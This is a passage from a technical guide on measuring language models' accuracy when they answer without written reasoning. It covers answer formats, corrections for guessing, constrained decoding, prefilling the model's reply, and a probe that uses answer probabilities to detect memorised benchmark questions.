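Huginn answered 19% of 2,000 small arithmetic questions correctly. On GSM8K with 64 loops, it scored 4.70% without written steps. With written steps, it scored 24.87% under a strict rule for extracting the answer and 38.13% under a more flexible one. More loops raised accuracy only slightly, from 3.11% with 4 loops to 4.93% with 32, and then it levelled off.

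Lu and colleagues don't report how often Huginn complied. This doesn't matter for one analysis, in which they ran the model forward once per question and examined its internal states on the way to the next token, because that leaves no room for a written step. Written working could have affected the GSM8K scores, but there are two indirect signs that the design worked. The strict and flexible rules gave identical scores at all seven loop settings, as one would expect if the replies contained only a single number. The score was also very low. If Huginn had written full solutions for a fifth of the questions and got them right at its usual strict rate of about 25%, those replies alone would have produced a score of about 5%, which would account for the entire observed score. So Huginn probably wrote out its working in a small minority of replies at most.

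This argument works for a weak model with a large gap between its scores with and without steps. It would not work for a strong model that scored 80% under the same prompt, because that score could be due to skill or non-compliance. Lu and colleagues used the system message and the examples together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. An evaluator can test this for a particular model by running a few dozen questions with the system message alone, the examples alone and both, and comparing how often the model shows its working.

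### A condition called "Nothing"

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, February 2026) used a no-reasoning condition for a different purpose, to test how accuracy changes when a model has to reason in a restricted way or runs out of tokens partway through. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 attempted problems from GSM8K and from the harder AIME and HMMT competitions under five conditions. The models could reason only in code, only in natural-language comments, in both, in an ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. In the last condition, called "Nothing", the model had to output the final answer directly.

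Su and colleagues enforced the conditions with system prompts, which they don't print. They chose models that can switch between reasoning and non-reasoning modes, but they don't list the settings used for each condition. They measured success by whether the final answer was correct, and they don't report checking whether replies in the "Nothing" condition contained working or whether the providers billed for hidden reasoning.

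The condition clearly had some effect. On HMMT, accuracy under "Nothing" dropped to between 3% and 10% for GPT-5.1, Grok and DeepSeek. Gemini still scored 50%, though some of that may come from hidden reasoning, since its lowest setting may not turn thinking fully off.

It is harder to believe that the GSM8K answers were direct. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 100% across all models and conditions, so every model scored at least 79% with "Nothing". GPT-5.4, which gave bare answers to every GSM8K question under the strict instruction, lost 22.7 points and so can't have scored above 77.3%. It would be surprising if the older GPT-5.1 did better without any working. The two groups may have used different questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it is a good reason for an evaluator to go back and read the replies.

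The token limits raise another doubt about the "Nothing" condition. Su and colleagues measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, separately for each benchmark and condition, and then reran the problems with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a reply containing only the answer would take one to three tokens, and 30% of that is less than one token. Yet DeepSeek scored 47% on AIME under "Nothing" at the 30% limit. Either the unlimited replies were much longer than a bare number, or the limit didn't apply to this condition as described. Longer replies needn't have contained reasoning, since an introductory sentence would also add tokens, but a count of replies with working would have shown whether they did.

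This affects their main finding, which is that a chain of thought cut off partway can be worse than none. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek scored 53% under "Nothing" and 17% with a truncated chain. At the 10% limit, Gemini scored 67% and 17%. The truncated scores are low because a model that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer usually gets no credit. Su and colleagues suggest that half-finished reasoning also misleads the model. Their "Nothing" scores may still be a fair description of what a user gets by asking these models for a quick answer, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the models do without reasoning, because nobody checked that the models weren't reasoning.

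The samples also seem small. The percentages quoted for AIME and HMMT all match multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 problems per benchmark. If so, DeepSeek's 47% and 53% differ by two problems.

Their truncation results show why a token limit is a poor substitute for an instruction to answer directly. At the 10% limit, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored close to 0% when they reasoned in code, comments or an ordinary chain of thought. A token limit only cuts off the model's reply partway through its reasoning, so the low score reflects the length of that reasoning, not the model's ability to answer without it.

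## Choosing the form of the answer

If telling a model to give only the answer doesn't work, an evaluator can change the form of answer the question asks for. The answer space is the set of replies a question allows, such as yes or no, one of four letters, or any number. A narrower answer space makes bare answers more common, but it also lets a model score well without working out the result.

### The same questions in three forms

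Models write far less working on yes/no benchmarks than on maths benchmarks, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. To isolate the effect of answer form, Lei and colleagues took questions with numeric answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and asked each one in its original multiple-choice form, as a yes/no check of a proposed answer, and as an open question. One question asks for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. The multiple-choice form offers 2500, 2, 50 and 25, and the yes/no form asks whether 50 is correct.

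Qwen3-32B gave these results with thinking off and no further instruction:

| Form | Accuracy | Answer-only rate | Explicit inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

The mathematics is the same in every row, so the form of the answer has a large effect on compliance, but it isn't enough by itself. More than a third of the yes/no replies contained working, and the smaller Qwen3-4B gave a bare answer to only 12.1% of the yes/no items. With the strict instruction added, both models gave bare answers to at least 99% of the yes/no items, and Qwen3-32B did so on 82.7% of the open ones.

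The 25-point drop in accuracy on the open form can't come from missing working, because nearly all of those replies contained some. More likely, some multiple-choice questions no longer have one exact answer once the options are removed. If the listed option is 3.3 and the model calculates 3.317, a scorer that compares exact values, as the study's did, marks the model wrong. The gap was no smaller with thinking on (72.7% against 43.9%). An evaluator who removes the options from an existing benchmark should therefore read the questions and drop those that no longer have one exact answer.

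### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing scores 50% on yes/no questions by guessing at random, 25% with four options, and 0.1% when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The usual correction assumes that the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess is right with probability $g$, the observed score is $S = K + (1-K)g$, so

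$$K = \frac{S-g}{1-g}$$

Qwen3-32B scored 69.6% on the yes/no form under the strict instruction. The correction gives (0.696 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 39.2%.

| Form, strict instruction | Answer-only rate | Raw accuracy | Guess rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 100% | 69.6% | 50% | 39.2% |
| Multiple choice | 94.1% | 52.9% | 10–25% | 37–48% |
| Open-ended | 82.7% | 40.4% | about 0% | 40.4% |

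The multiple-choice row has a range because MMLU questions have four options and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. The raw scores are up to 29 points apart, but the corrected scores are close, so most of the apparent advantage of the closed forms in this run probably came from guessing.

The answer-only rate still has to be reported alongside the corrected score. Qwen3-4B scored 60.4% on the yes/no form, which corrects to 20.8%. It scored 48.6% on the open form, but it gave a bare answer to only 13.4% of those questions.

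The correction fails when the model can rule out options. In the rectangle question, the area can't exceed half the square of the diagonal, or 62.5, which rules out 2500. An area of 2 is far too small for a rectangle of that shape. A model that eliminated all but two options on every question and then picked at random would score about 50%, and its corrected score would imply that it knew a third of the answers.

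Yes/no questions have a similar problem, because a false proposal is often easy to reject. For the pen problem, 67 is impossible because the answer, 12 × 8 − 30, is even. Models can also lean towards one reply. On MMLU questions in yes/no form, Qwen3-4B under the strict instruction accepted 52.9% of the true proposals and rejected 85.2% of the false ones, which is 69% accuracy with equal numbers of each. If three quarters of the proposals had been false, the same behaviour would have scored 77%, and a model that always replied "no" would have scored 75%. A yes/no test needs equal numbers of true and false proposals and a separate accuracy for each.

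Multiple-choice answers also depend on the order of the options. Shuffling the options on MMLU changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy by less than a percentage point under the strict instruction, but the model kept the same answer on only 88.3% of the questions. Qwen3-4B kept the same answer on 80.7%.

### Checking instead of computing

Multiple-choice options help a model most when it can reason about them in writing. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores predicted free-text performance well when models reasoned before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored much higher than they did in free text, because they used the information in the options.

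In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models answered the same calculation problems twice, first with the multiple-choice options visible and then with the options hidden, by writing a program to compute the value. When the program's answer was far off, the multiple-choice reply often contained the same wrong value, followed by the nearest listed option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its value was not among the options and chose one anyway.

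A no-reasoning condition removes the written text in which models compare options. It is much less clear whether a model can compare them in its latent computation. The corrected scores above suggest that Qwen3-32B gained little from any such comparison, but they come from one model and one set of questions.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes multiple-choice verification, a partial remedy in which the model sees each option separately and decides whether it is correct, so it cannot compare options. If the evaluator gives credit only when all four decisions are right, random guessing earns 1/16, or about 6%. This takes four calls per question, and the model is still only checking proposed answers. To learn whether a model can produce 66 without writing 96, the evaluator has to ask for the number.

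### Limiting what the model can write

With an open-ended question, the model may again write out its reasoning despite being told not to, so the evaluator needs another way to prevent this. Restricting the output format can do so mechanically.

A token cap stops the reply after a fixed number of tokens, so it blocks only long working. Its strictness depends on the model, because some models write one digit per token and others write up to three. Under a three-token cap, the second kind of model could fit "96,66", which includes the intermediate value, while the first kind would need five tokens. A cap also doesn't make the model answer immediately, as the truncated replies that Su and colleagues collected show.

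Token caps also count hidden or marked-off reasoning on many systems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's early accuracy of 27.2% was an artefact of truncated thinking.

Before the model chooses each token, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero. The rule can be a regular expression (a compact pattern for strings), a grammar, or a JSON schema, which lists the named fields a structured reply must contain and the type of each.

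A regular expression that permits only one to three digits followed by the end of the reply blocks words, operators, spaces and equations. The pattern should forbid leading zeros, because "066" gives the model an extra forward pass and most programs still read it as 66. It also has to permit every correct answer. A digits-only pattern would prevent the model from correctly answering the MATH question from the previous section whose answer is −9.

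A schema with a single integer field has much the same effect. The reply to the pen problem must take the form `{"answer": 66}`, and JSON doesn't allow leading zeros in numbers. Many commercial providers accept a schema but not an arbitrary pattern, so a schema is often the only strict option for a closed model.

Schemas readmit reasoning easily, because most people who write them want the reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use one with a text field called "reason" before the integer field "answer". *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) has a field called "think_step_by_step" before "final_answer". A reply with "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66" in the first field and 66 in the second satisfies such a schema perfectly, and a program that reads only the second field sees a bare 66. An evaluator who borrows a schema should check for:

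- any text or list field that comes before the answer
- an answer field of type string, which can hold "96 − 30 = 66"
- permission for extra fields, which the JSON Schema standard grants unless the author forbids it
- a free-writing allowance. Nguyen and colleagues use a decoding library, Litelines, with an option that lets the model write freely before the constraint starts, and their example sets the limit at 600 tokens.

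Field names can matter too. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) tests what happens when the only instruction to reason is in a field's name. A single integer field leaves the model nowhere to write its reasoning, but a neutral name such as "answer" still has no downside.

Constraining the form of the answer does not constrain a separate thinking block. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), models tested with thinking on reasoned freely first, and the grammar applied only to the output that followed. A correctly formatted `{"answer": 66}` can therefore come after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

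### Whether constraints lower accuracy

Several studies have found that models do worse when they must answer in a fixed format, but they differ on the cause. Lee and colleagues compared free-form replies with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on maths, science and logic questions. With thinking off, asking for the format in the prompt lowered the scores of six open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it in the decoder lowered them by a further 1.6. The request alone had almost no effect on the scores of three newer commercial models.

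*Inference for Reasoning Models* found nearly the reverse. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper covers only these three models and calls the gpt-oss-20b figure noisy. Lee and colleagues report a similar outlier, GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 when the provider enforced XML but gained 2.2 when it enforced JSON. The effect of enforcement evidently depends on the model and format, so the evaluator has to measure it on the model under test.

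Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that enforcement alone can't hurt, under conditions that matter here. They hold the prompt, the format and any earlier reasoning fixed. Let $P(Y^*)$ be the model's probability of writing the correct answer, and $Z_t$ the share of its probability on permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to that answer. With enforcement, the probability becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

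Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the probability can't fall as long as the rule permits the correct answer.

Suppose a model with one token per digit starts its reply to the pen problem with a word 60% of the time, a 6 30% of the time and another digit 10% of the time. After a 6, it writes the second 6 with probability 0.9 and never writes a word. Without enforcement, it immediately answers "66" 27% of the time. A digits-only rule removes the words, so $Z_1$ is 0.4 and the rate rises to 67.5%.

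However, when the unconstrained model starts with a word, it usually goes on to write out its working. If it then gets the right answer 95% of the time, its overall accuracy is 27% + 57%, or 84%. Enforcement lowers this to 67.5%, even though it more than doubles the chance of a correct immediate answer. The proof doesn't cover this loss, because the working is no longer held fixed. Evaluators of direct answers want the loss, since it is the effect of removing the working.

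The published accuracy losses also come largely from models that were still allowed to reason. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to models having to reason and produce the format in one output, and a single integer field contains no reasoning for the format to disrupt. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a different risk for small models, "wrong answer, valid schema". A digits-only rule always produces a number, even when the model doesn't know the answer, so readable output doesn't show that the constraint is harmless.

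To check whether enforcement causes unintended damage, the evaluator can run the same prompt at temperature zero with and without it, then compare the replies to questions where the unenforced reply was already in the required form. Enforcement should leave those replies unchanged, because every token in them was both the model's first choice and permitted. If many answers change, the set-up is probably at fault, for example because the model normally starts its answers with a space that the pattern forbids.

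### Answers that take more than one token

A reply that contains only digits can still take several forward passes, depending on how the tokeniser splits the digits into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) gives the number of tokens in an $n$-digit number as $\lceil n/c \rceil$, or $n/c$ rounded up, where $c$ is the maximum number of digits per token.

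| Answer | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2 passes | 1 pass |
| 13215 | 5 passes | 2 passes |
| 236654 | 6 passes | 2 passes |

The forward passes that produce a multi-token answer aren't reasoning steps, but they let a model spread out the work, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains. A model with multi-digit tokens has to compute the whole sum in one pass when the answer fits in one token, while a model with single-digit tokens only has to find the next digit in each pass.

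For a two-digit sum this makes little difference because, as with the 66 of the pen problem, the hard digit comes first.

The number of digits per token matters a lot for a long product. For example, 347 × 682 is 236,654, and a rough estimate, 350 × 680 = 238,000, is enough to get the first two digits. A model that writes one digit per token can write those two and then work out the harder third digit in its third forward pass. A model that writes three digits per token has to produce 236 in its first pass, so it must already know the product to within a thousand. In a 28-layer network, the single-digit model has run 84 layers by the time it commits to the third digit, compared with 28 for the three-digit model.

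A comparison of the two models on long products therefore reflects both their latent computation and the way each model writes numbers. The way digits are grouped further handicaps three-digit models. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, so 13215 becomes 132 and 15, and the place value of a group depends on the length of the number. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that grouping from the left makes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at arithmetic.

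### A recommended item format

For most direct-answer maths tests, the best choice is an open question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. AIME problems already have this form, and Nguyen and colleagues put the range in the prompt. The pen problem also has it, and many other school-level questions will fit after a change of numbers. The evaluator turns thinking off, gives the strict instruction, and enforces the range with a pattern or with a schema that has a single integer field and no free-writing allowance.

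The 0.1% guess rate is correct only if answers are spread evenly over the range, and they rarely are. If 4% of the items have the answer 12, a model that always replies "12" scores 4%. The evaluator should report the score from always giving the most common answer as the baseline, and change the numbers in some problems if that score is high.

Enforcement guarantees a visible answer-only rate of 100%, so the rate no longer shows whether the model follows the instruction. Running some of the questions without enforcement shows how often the model would have complied anyway. If a provider offers no enforcement, the evaluator has to rely on the instruction and count violations.

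This format excludes fractions, negative numbers, algebraic expressions and proofs, and therefore much of harder mathematics. It also gives models that write one digit per token up to three forward passes. An evaluator who needs exactly one pass can use questions whose whole answer is a single digit, but a random guess will then be right 10% of the time. Asking for the last digit of a larger answer is no substitute, because that digit is often much easier to find than the whole number.

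The wrapper can also affect accuracy, because `{"answer": ` or an answer box puts several tokens between the question and the number, and these can act like filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's immediate-answer accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. That filler may have been much longer than a wrapper, but the evaluator should still use the same wrapper for every model and report it with the score.

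## Starting the answer for the model and scoring answer probabilities

With a prefill, the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them. If those words are `The answer is \boxed{`, the next token already falls inside the answer box, so the model cannot write any working before the box. An evaluator who can see a model's token probabilities can also skip generation and measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

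### How a prefill works

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends. After the marker that opens its own turn, the model predicts the next token. On the pen problem, a model trained to explain itself will probably begin with something like "The shop starts with".

With a prefill, the software places the evaluator's words after the marker that opens the model's turn and leaves the turn unfinished. The model then predicts the next token as if it had written those words itself. If the words announce an answer and end with an opening brace, the most probable next token is usually the start of an answer. In a hybrid model, the prefill has to come after a closed thinking block.

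The same words do very little in the user's message. When Lei and colleagues tested this with thinking off, all three Qwen3 models still gave no bare answers on GSM8K or MATH, and their accuracy stayed within about a point of the accuracy with thinking off alone. On MMLU, Qwen3-235B's answer-only rate fell from 32.3% to 7.3%.

This is because the user's turn ends before the model's turn begins, so the model's first token is unconstrained. The model can treat the phrase as a description of how its reply should end and write a page of working first.

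### Which services accept a prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its input, so they can always prefill the answer. Commercial services differ on whether they allow this, and some have changed their rules.

Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, the feature that let developers start the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request includes a prefill, as Fable 5 did, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. The change goes back at least to Claude 4.6, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from Agno, which makes software for building AI agents.

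Agno's remedy can mislead evaluators. Its software adds a user message after the prefilled text, so the request succeeds without an error, but the model starts a new reply instead of continuing that text.

DeepSeek accepts prefills as a beta feature. Its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* requires the last message in the request to have the assistant's role and `prefix` set to true. The *Chat Completions API* adds that this setting forces the reply to begin with the supplied text. Huawei Cloud's documentation, updated in August 2026, describes the same kind of completion for DeepSeek-V3.2.

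The evidence that Mistral supports prefills is weaker. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a tool that connects to many providers, lists Mistral, DeepSeek and Anthropic as supporting them. The Anthropic entry is wrong for current Claude models, so an evaluator should check the Mistral entry with Mistral.

Lan and colleagues treat prefilling as impossible for GPT models. Lei and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash out of their prefill test because they couldn't verify that either service lets a caller start the reply.

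To test whether a service continues the supplied text, the evaluator can prefill the pen problem with `The answer is \boxed{7`, which starts a wrong answer. A model that continues the text will add another digit or close the box, while one that starts afresh will write a new sentence or a complete answer of its own.

### The prefill experiment

In their sixth setting, M6, Lei and colleagues started each reply with `The answer is \boxed{` for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model answered the same 5,687 questions, 1,000 from each of five benchmarks and all 687 from StrategyQA, for a total of 22,748 replies. The Qwen models ran locally, and DeepSeek ran through a service that continues a supplied prefix. The researchers set the temperature to zero and requested thinking off for all four models.

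Under a prefill the answer comes first, so they changed how they split the reply. They take the answer from the first box, even if the model corrects it later. They check everything else the service returns, including explanations after the box, for reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy across the four models.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Strict instruction | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
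| Yes/no | 83.85% | 83.93% | 74.66% |
| Multiple choice | 77.68% | 72.68% | 59.93% |
| Open-ended maths | 83.78% | 71.60% | 32.76% |

The prefill cost 51 points on open-ended maths, far more than the strict instruction did. Yet only 69.43% of all replies were answer-only. The rest took several forms:

- In 10.29%, the model answered and then added text without another box. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, for example, Qwen3-235B answered no and then explained that pears are less dense than water.
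- In 5.82%, it wrote one or more further boxes that repeated the first answer.
- In 6.30%, at least one later box differed from the first. On a question about a crab and a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B began with "yes", compared the sizes and corrected itself to "no".
- In 8.16%, the first box was unusable.

### Working after the box and working inside it

Most of the extra text is harmless because a model generates its tokens in order, so text written after an answer can't change it. In the clearest example, Qwen3-4B on open-ended maths, only 1% of replies were answer-only, and 98.9% contained explicit inference outside the first box. The model gave its first answer before it wrote the working, so its 18.6% accuracy is a fair direct-answer score, even though the no-reasoning condition failed almost completely by the rules for an ordinary reply.

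This holds only if the program scores the first box. The usual rule scores the last readable answer, so it would credit answers the model corrected after the first box. An evaluator can also stop generation when the first box closes, which saves tokens and leaves only one box to score. If answers can contain braces, as LaTeX fractions do, the program has to stop at the brace that matches the box's opening brace.

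Text in a separate reasoning field still counts as a violation, because it may have come before the answer.

Working written inside the box, by contrast, can change the answer, but the text measures don't detect it. If nothing follows the box, a reply such as Qwen3-235B's "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" counts as answer-only. Lei and colleagues don't report how common such replies were.

Qwen3-235B's accuracy doesn't show whether it wrote calculations in the box. It scored 40.65% on open-ended maths under the prefill, against about 86% with thinking off, when it nearly always wrote out its solutions. If calculations in the box were right as often as those solutions, nearly half of its replies could have contained them without pushing the score above 40.65%. Its answer-only rate of 94.45% is therefore an upper limit on how often it answered directly.

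For whole-number answers, the earlier rule that the box may hold only a number catches these replies. On an open model, the evaluator can combine the prefill with digits-only decoding so that the model can't write the sum.

### Boxes that the program could not read

DeepSeek produced 1,854 of the 1,856 unusable first boxes, in 32.6% of its replies. Of all the unusable boxes, 877 were empty, the model never closed 532, and the program could not extract an answer from the other 447. Lei and colleagues counted all of them as wrong.

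Some of these replies contained an answer that a person could read. In one, DeepSeek left the box empty and then wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state". In another, it wrote B but never closed the box. A program that marks these replies wrong is partly measuring whether the model followed the answer format.

On open-ended maths, about 457 of DeepSeek's 2,000 boxes were unusable, and its reported accuracy was 38.25%. If the model had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would have been 61%. Its direct-answer accuracy could lie anywhere between the two, which is too wide a range to compare it with another model. Evaluators should report the unusable share beside the score, and fix the set-up before running the full test if that share is more than a few percent.

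### What the accuracy loss means

The prefill also lowered accuracy on yes/no questions, by about 9 points on average, even though there was little written reasoning to remove. With thinking off, explicit inference appeared in 1.26% of Qwen3-4B's yes/no replies, none of Qwen3-32B's and 12.15% of Qwen3-235B's. The removal of written steps is the obvious explanation for the fall on open-ended maths, but it may not be the only one.

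That fall is mostly an artefact of the question mix. With thinking off, the two smaller Qwen models answered all 3,270 BoolQ questions, which are fairly easy, and 687 harder StrategyQA questions. With the prefill, they answered the same StrategyQA questions but only 1,000 of the BoolQ questions. Reweighting the published thinking-off scores to match the prefill run's mix gives a fairer comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with thinking off and then with the prefill. The DeepSeek thinking-off scores are inferred from the four-model averages.

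| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 → 77 | 65 → 55 | 80 → 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 → 82 | 76 → 68 | 83 → 34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84 → 84 | 82 → 73 | 86 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83 → 56 | 86 → 43 | 87 → 38 |

On yes/no questions, each Qwen model lost less than half a point. Of the 9.19-point average fall, DeepSeek accounts for about 6.7 points and the changed mix of questions for about 2.3. Most of DeepSeek's loss is explained by unusable output, since about 28% of its boxed answers to yes/no questions could not be used. The DeepSeek run also used a different model version from the one used in the earlier settings, so the rest of its loss may not be due to the prefill.

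The prefilled phrase alone caused almost no loss for the Qwen models. They lost points where they had been writing out steps, and lost the most on open-ended maths, where nearly every reply had included steps. Almost all their boxed answers were readable, so most of the 45 to 61 points they lost there probably comes from answering without steps. The yes/no check can't prove this, because "yes" is an easy way to continue the prefilled phrase and a fraction or an algebraic expression may not be.

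The prefill also changes the ranking of the Qwen models. Under the strict instruction, the 32B model came last on maths because it was the only one that often obeyed. With the prefill, scores rise with model size, as expected if they measure latent computation.

### The Zero-CoT Probe

The Zero-CoT Probe, which Lan and colleagues published in May 2026, tests for memorised benchmark questions. "Zero-CoT" means without chain of thought.

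OpenAI's o3-mini creates the altered questions for comparison by rewriting each original with a new story and new numbers of similar size, then works out the new solution. One GSM8K question has a 12-inch stack of 6 books at 80 pages to the inch, which gives 160 pages per book. Its altered copy has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks at 90 pages to the inch, which gives 270. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each new question and solution, and o3-mini tries again if either rejects it.

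Five people then checked 100 altered questions from each of GSM8K and MATH. They found 99 correct in each set, and judged 93 from GSM8K and 94 from MATH to be as difficult as the originals. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B could write out its steps, it scored about the same on both versions of GSM8K, with 95.8% on the original questions and 96.2% on the altered ones.

However, scores that close to 100% would hide a small difference in difficulty, and changed numbers could matter more to a model that has to calculate without writing out its steps. The near-equal direct scores on GSM1K, which was released after the model was trained, are better evidence. If altering the numbers made direct answers harder, scores should also have been lower on the altered GSM1K questions.

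The probe enforces the condition in one of two ways:

- For open models, it prefills the reply with `The final answer is: \[ \boxed{`.
- For closed models, it adds an instruction to the end of the question. The model must put only its final answer in the box, "directly without any other content before or after it".

Lan and colleagues write that these forced prompts consistently make models give the final answer directly. They report compliance rates for only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both of which received the instruction. On GSM8K, both models skipped the written steps every time. On the original MATH-500 questions, GPT-4o skipped them in 94.2% of replies and GPT-5.1 in 99.2%. The service reported no reasoning tokens for any forced reply.

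GPT-4o's forced replies on GSM8K were also short, averaging 10.4 characters. `\boxed{66}` is 10 characters long, so the average reply had no room for written arithmetic.

GPT-5.1 got 54.9% of the original GSM8K questions right under these conditions. It scored at least 79% on the same benchmark in Su and colleagues' "Nothing" condition, which adds to the doubt about that condition. The two studies may have used different questions, but a 24-point gap is hard to explain unless many of the "Nothing" replies contained written reasoning.

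Lan and colleagues report no compliance rates for the prefilled open models, and the M6 results contradict the general claim. With a very similar prefill, Qwen3-4B followed its answer with a worked solution nearly every time on maths, a third of DeepSeek's boxes were unusable, and at least one reply from Qwen3-235B included its working inside the box.

The claim is still probably right about the first answer, which is the part the test depends on. The tested Qwen3 model scored 27.75% on GSM8K under the prefill, far below what Qwen3 models score with written steps. If the scoring program had been crediting corrected answers, the score would have been much higher.

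There is weaker evidence that the instruction works across models. The instruction worked on two GPT models, and Lei and colleagues' strict instruction worked on a third, GPT-5.4, but mostly failed on maths with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that such prompts may lose their effect as developers train commercial models harder to reason step by step.

### Scoring an answer that the model never writes

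The Zero-CoT Probe scores each question on accuracy, consistency, and two measures based on the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer. Consistency is whether the direct answer matches the one the model gives after full reasoning, so an evaluator can check it without knowing the correct answer. The two probability measures don't require the model to generate anything.

To get these probabilities, the evaluator gives the model the question, the prefill and the correct answer as one text. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to each token of the correct answer.

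Let $\hat{x}$ be the question with the prefill, and let $t_1, \dots, t_K$ be the tokens of the correct answer. The first-token probability and the geometric mean over all the tokens are

$$P_{\text{first}} = p_1, \qquad P_{\text{all}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K)^{1/K}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to $t_k$ once it has read $\hat{x}$ and the answer tokens before $t_k$. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the chance that the model would write the whole answer. The geometric mean is the $K$-th root of that product, which stops long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens.

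Suppose a model with one token per digit gives the first 6 of "66" a probability of 0.5, and the second 6 a probability of 0.98 given the first. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is √0.49 = 0.70. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| Correct answer | Token probabilities | First token | Whole answer | Geometric mean |
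|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.5, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 66 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 236654 | 0.7 for each of six digits | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the model gets the highest first-token score even though it has worked out little more than that the answer is in the sixties. In the third row, the geometric mean is the same as in the first, but the model is only a quarter as likely to write the full answer. Evaluators should not report either measure as an accuracy.

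Real scores show the same effect. On altered GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the first token of the correct answer an average probability of 0.488, but its accuracy was 33.2%. Qwen models write one digit per token, so getting the first digit right is easier than getting the whole number right.

Because the model writes nothing, scoring this way avoids the sums in the box, empty boxes and later corrections seen in the prefill experiment. If the answer is a single token, the score also meets the single-pass definition. With a longer answer, the model predicts each later digit with the help of the correct digits before it, even if it would have got those wrong.

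A model's tendency to write out its working can still affect the result. On the question whose answer was 160, for example, Qwen3-235B began its box with "170 + 23". Both 160 and 170 start with the token 1, so a model about to write the sum would give that token a high probability, and the first-token measure would count this as progress towards 160. For whole numbers, the probability of the whole answer, including the closing brace, is therefore a safer measure. The closing brace also separates 66 from 660.

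The probability of the right answer alone doesn't show whether the model would have chosen it. An answer with a probability of 0.4 ranks first if the most likely alternative has 0.3, but second if that alternative has 0.5. To compute accuracy, the evaluator also has to score the alternatives. This takes two strings in total for a yes/no question and four for a four-option question. An integer answer from 0 to 999 takes a thousand, which is feasible on an open model but slow.

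The main advantage of probabilities is that they need fewer questions, because they record how close the model came as well as whether it was right. Lan and colleagues measure this with a score that they call Contamination Confidence. They first calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large between original and altered questions if the model had memorised nothing. For $p$ below $1/e$, or about 0.37, they convert it by

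$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{B+1}$$

and for larger $p$ they set $C$ to 0.5, which means no evidence. $B$ is the most that the data could favour memorisation over its absence, so $C$ is an upper limit on the probability that the model memorised the questions, starting from even odds. It is stricter than it may look. A p-value of 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, gives a $C$ of only 0.71.

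They tested the measures on a version of Qwen2.5-Math that they had trained on reworded olympiad problems. With 50 questions, the first-token probability reached a $C$ of 0.95. Accuracy reached only 0.89 with 200 questions, but 0.999 with 500. Consistency needed about 1,000 questions to reach 0.99.

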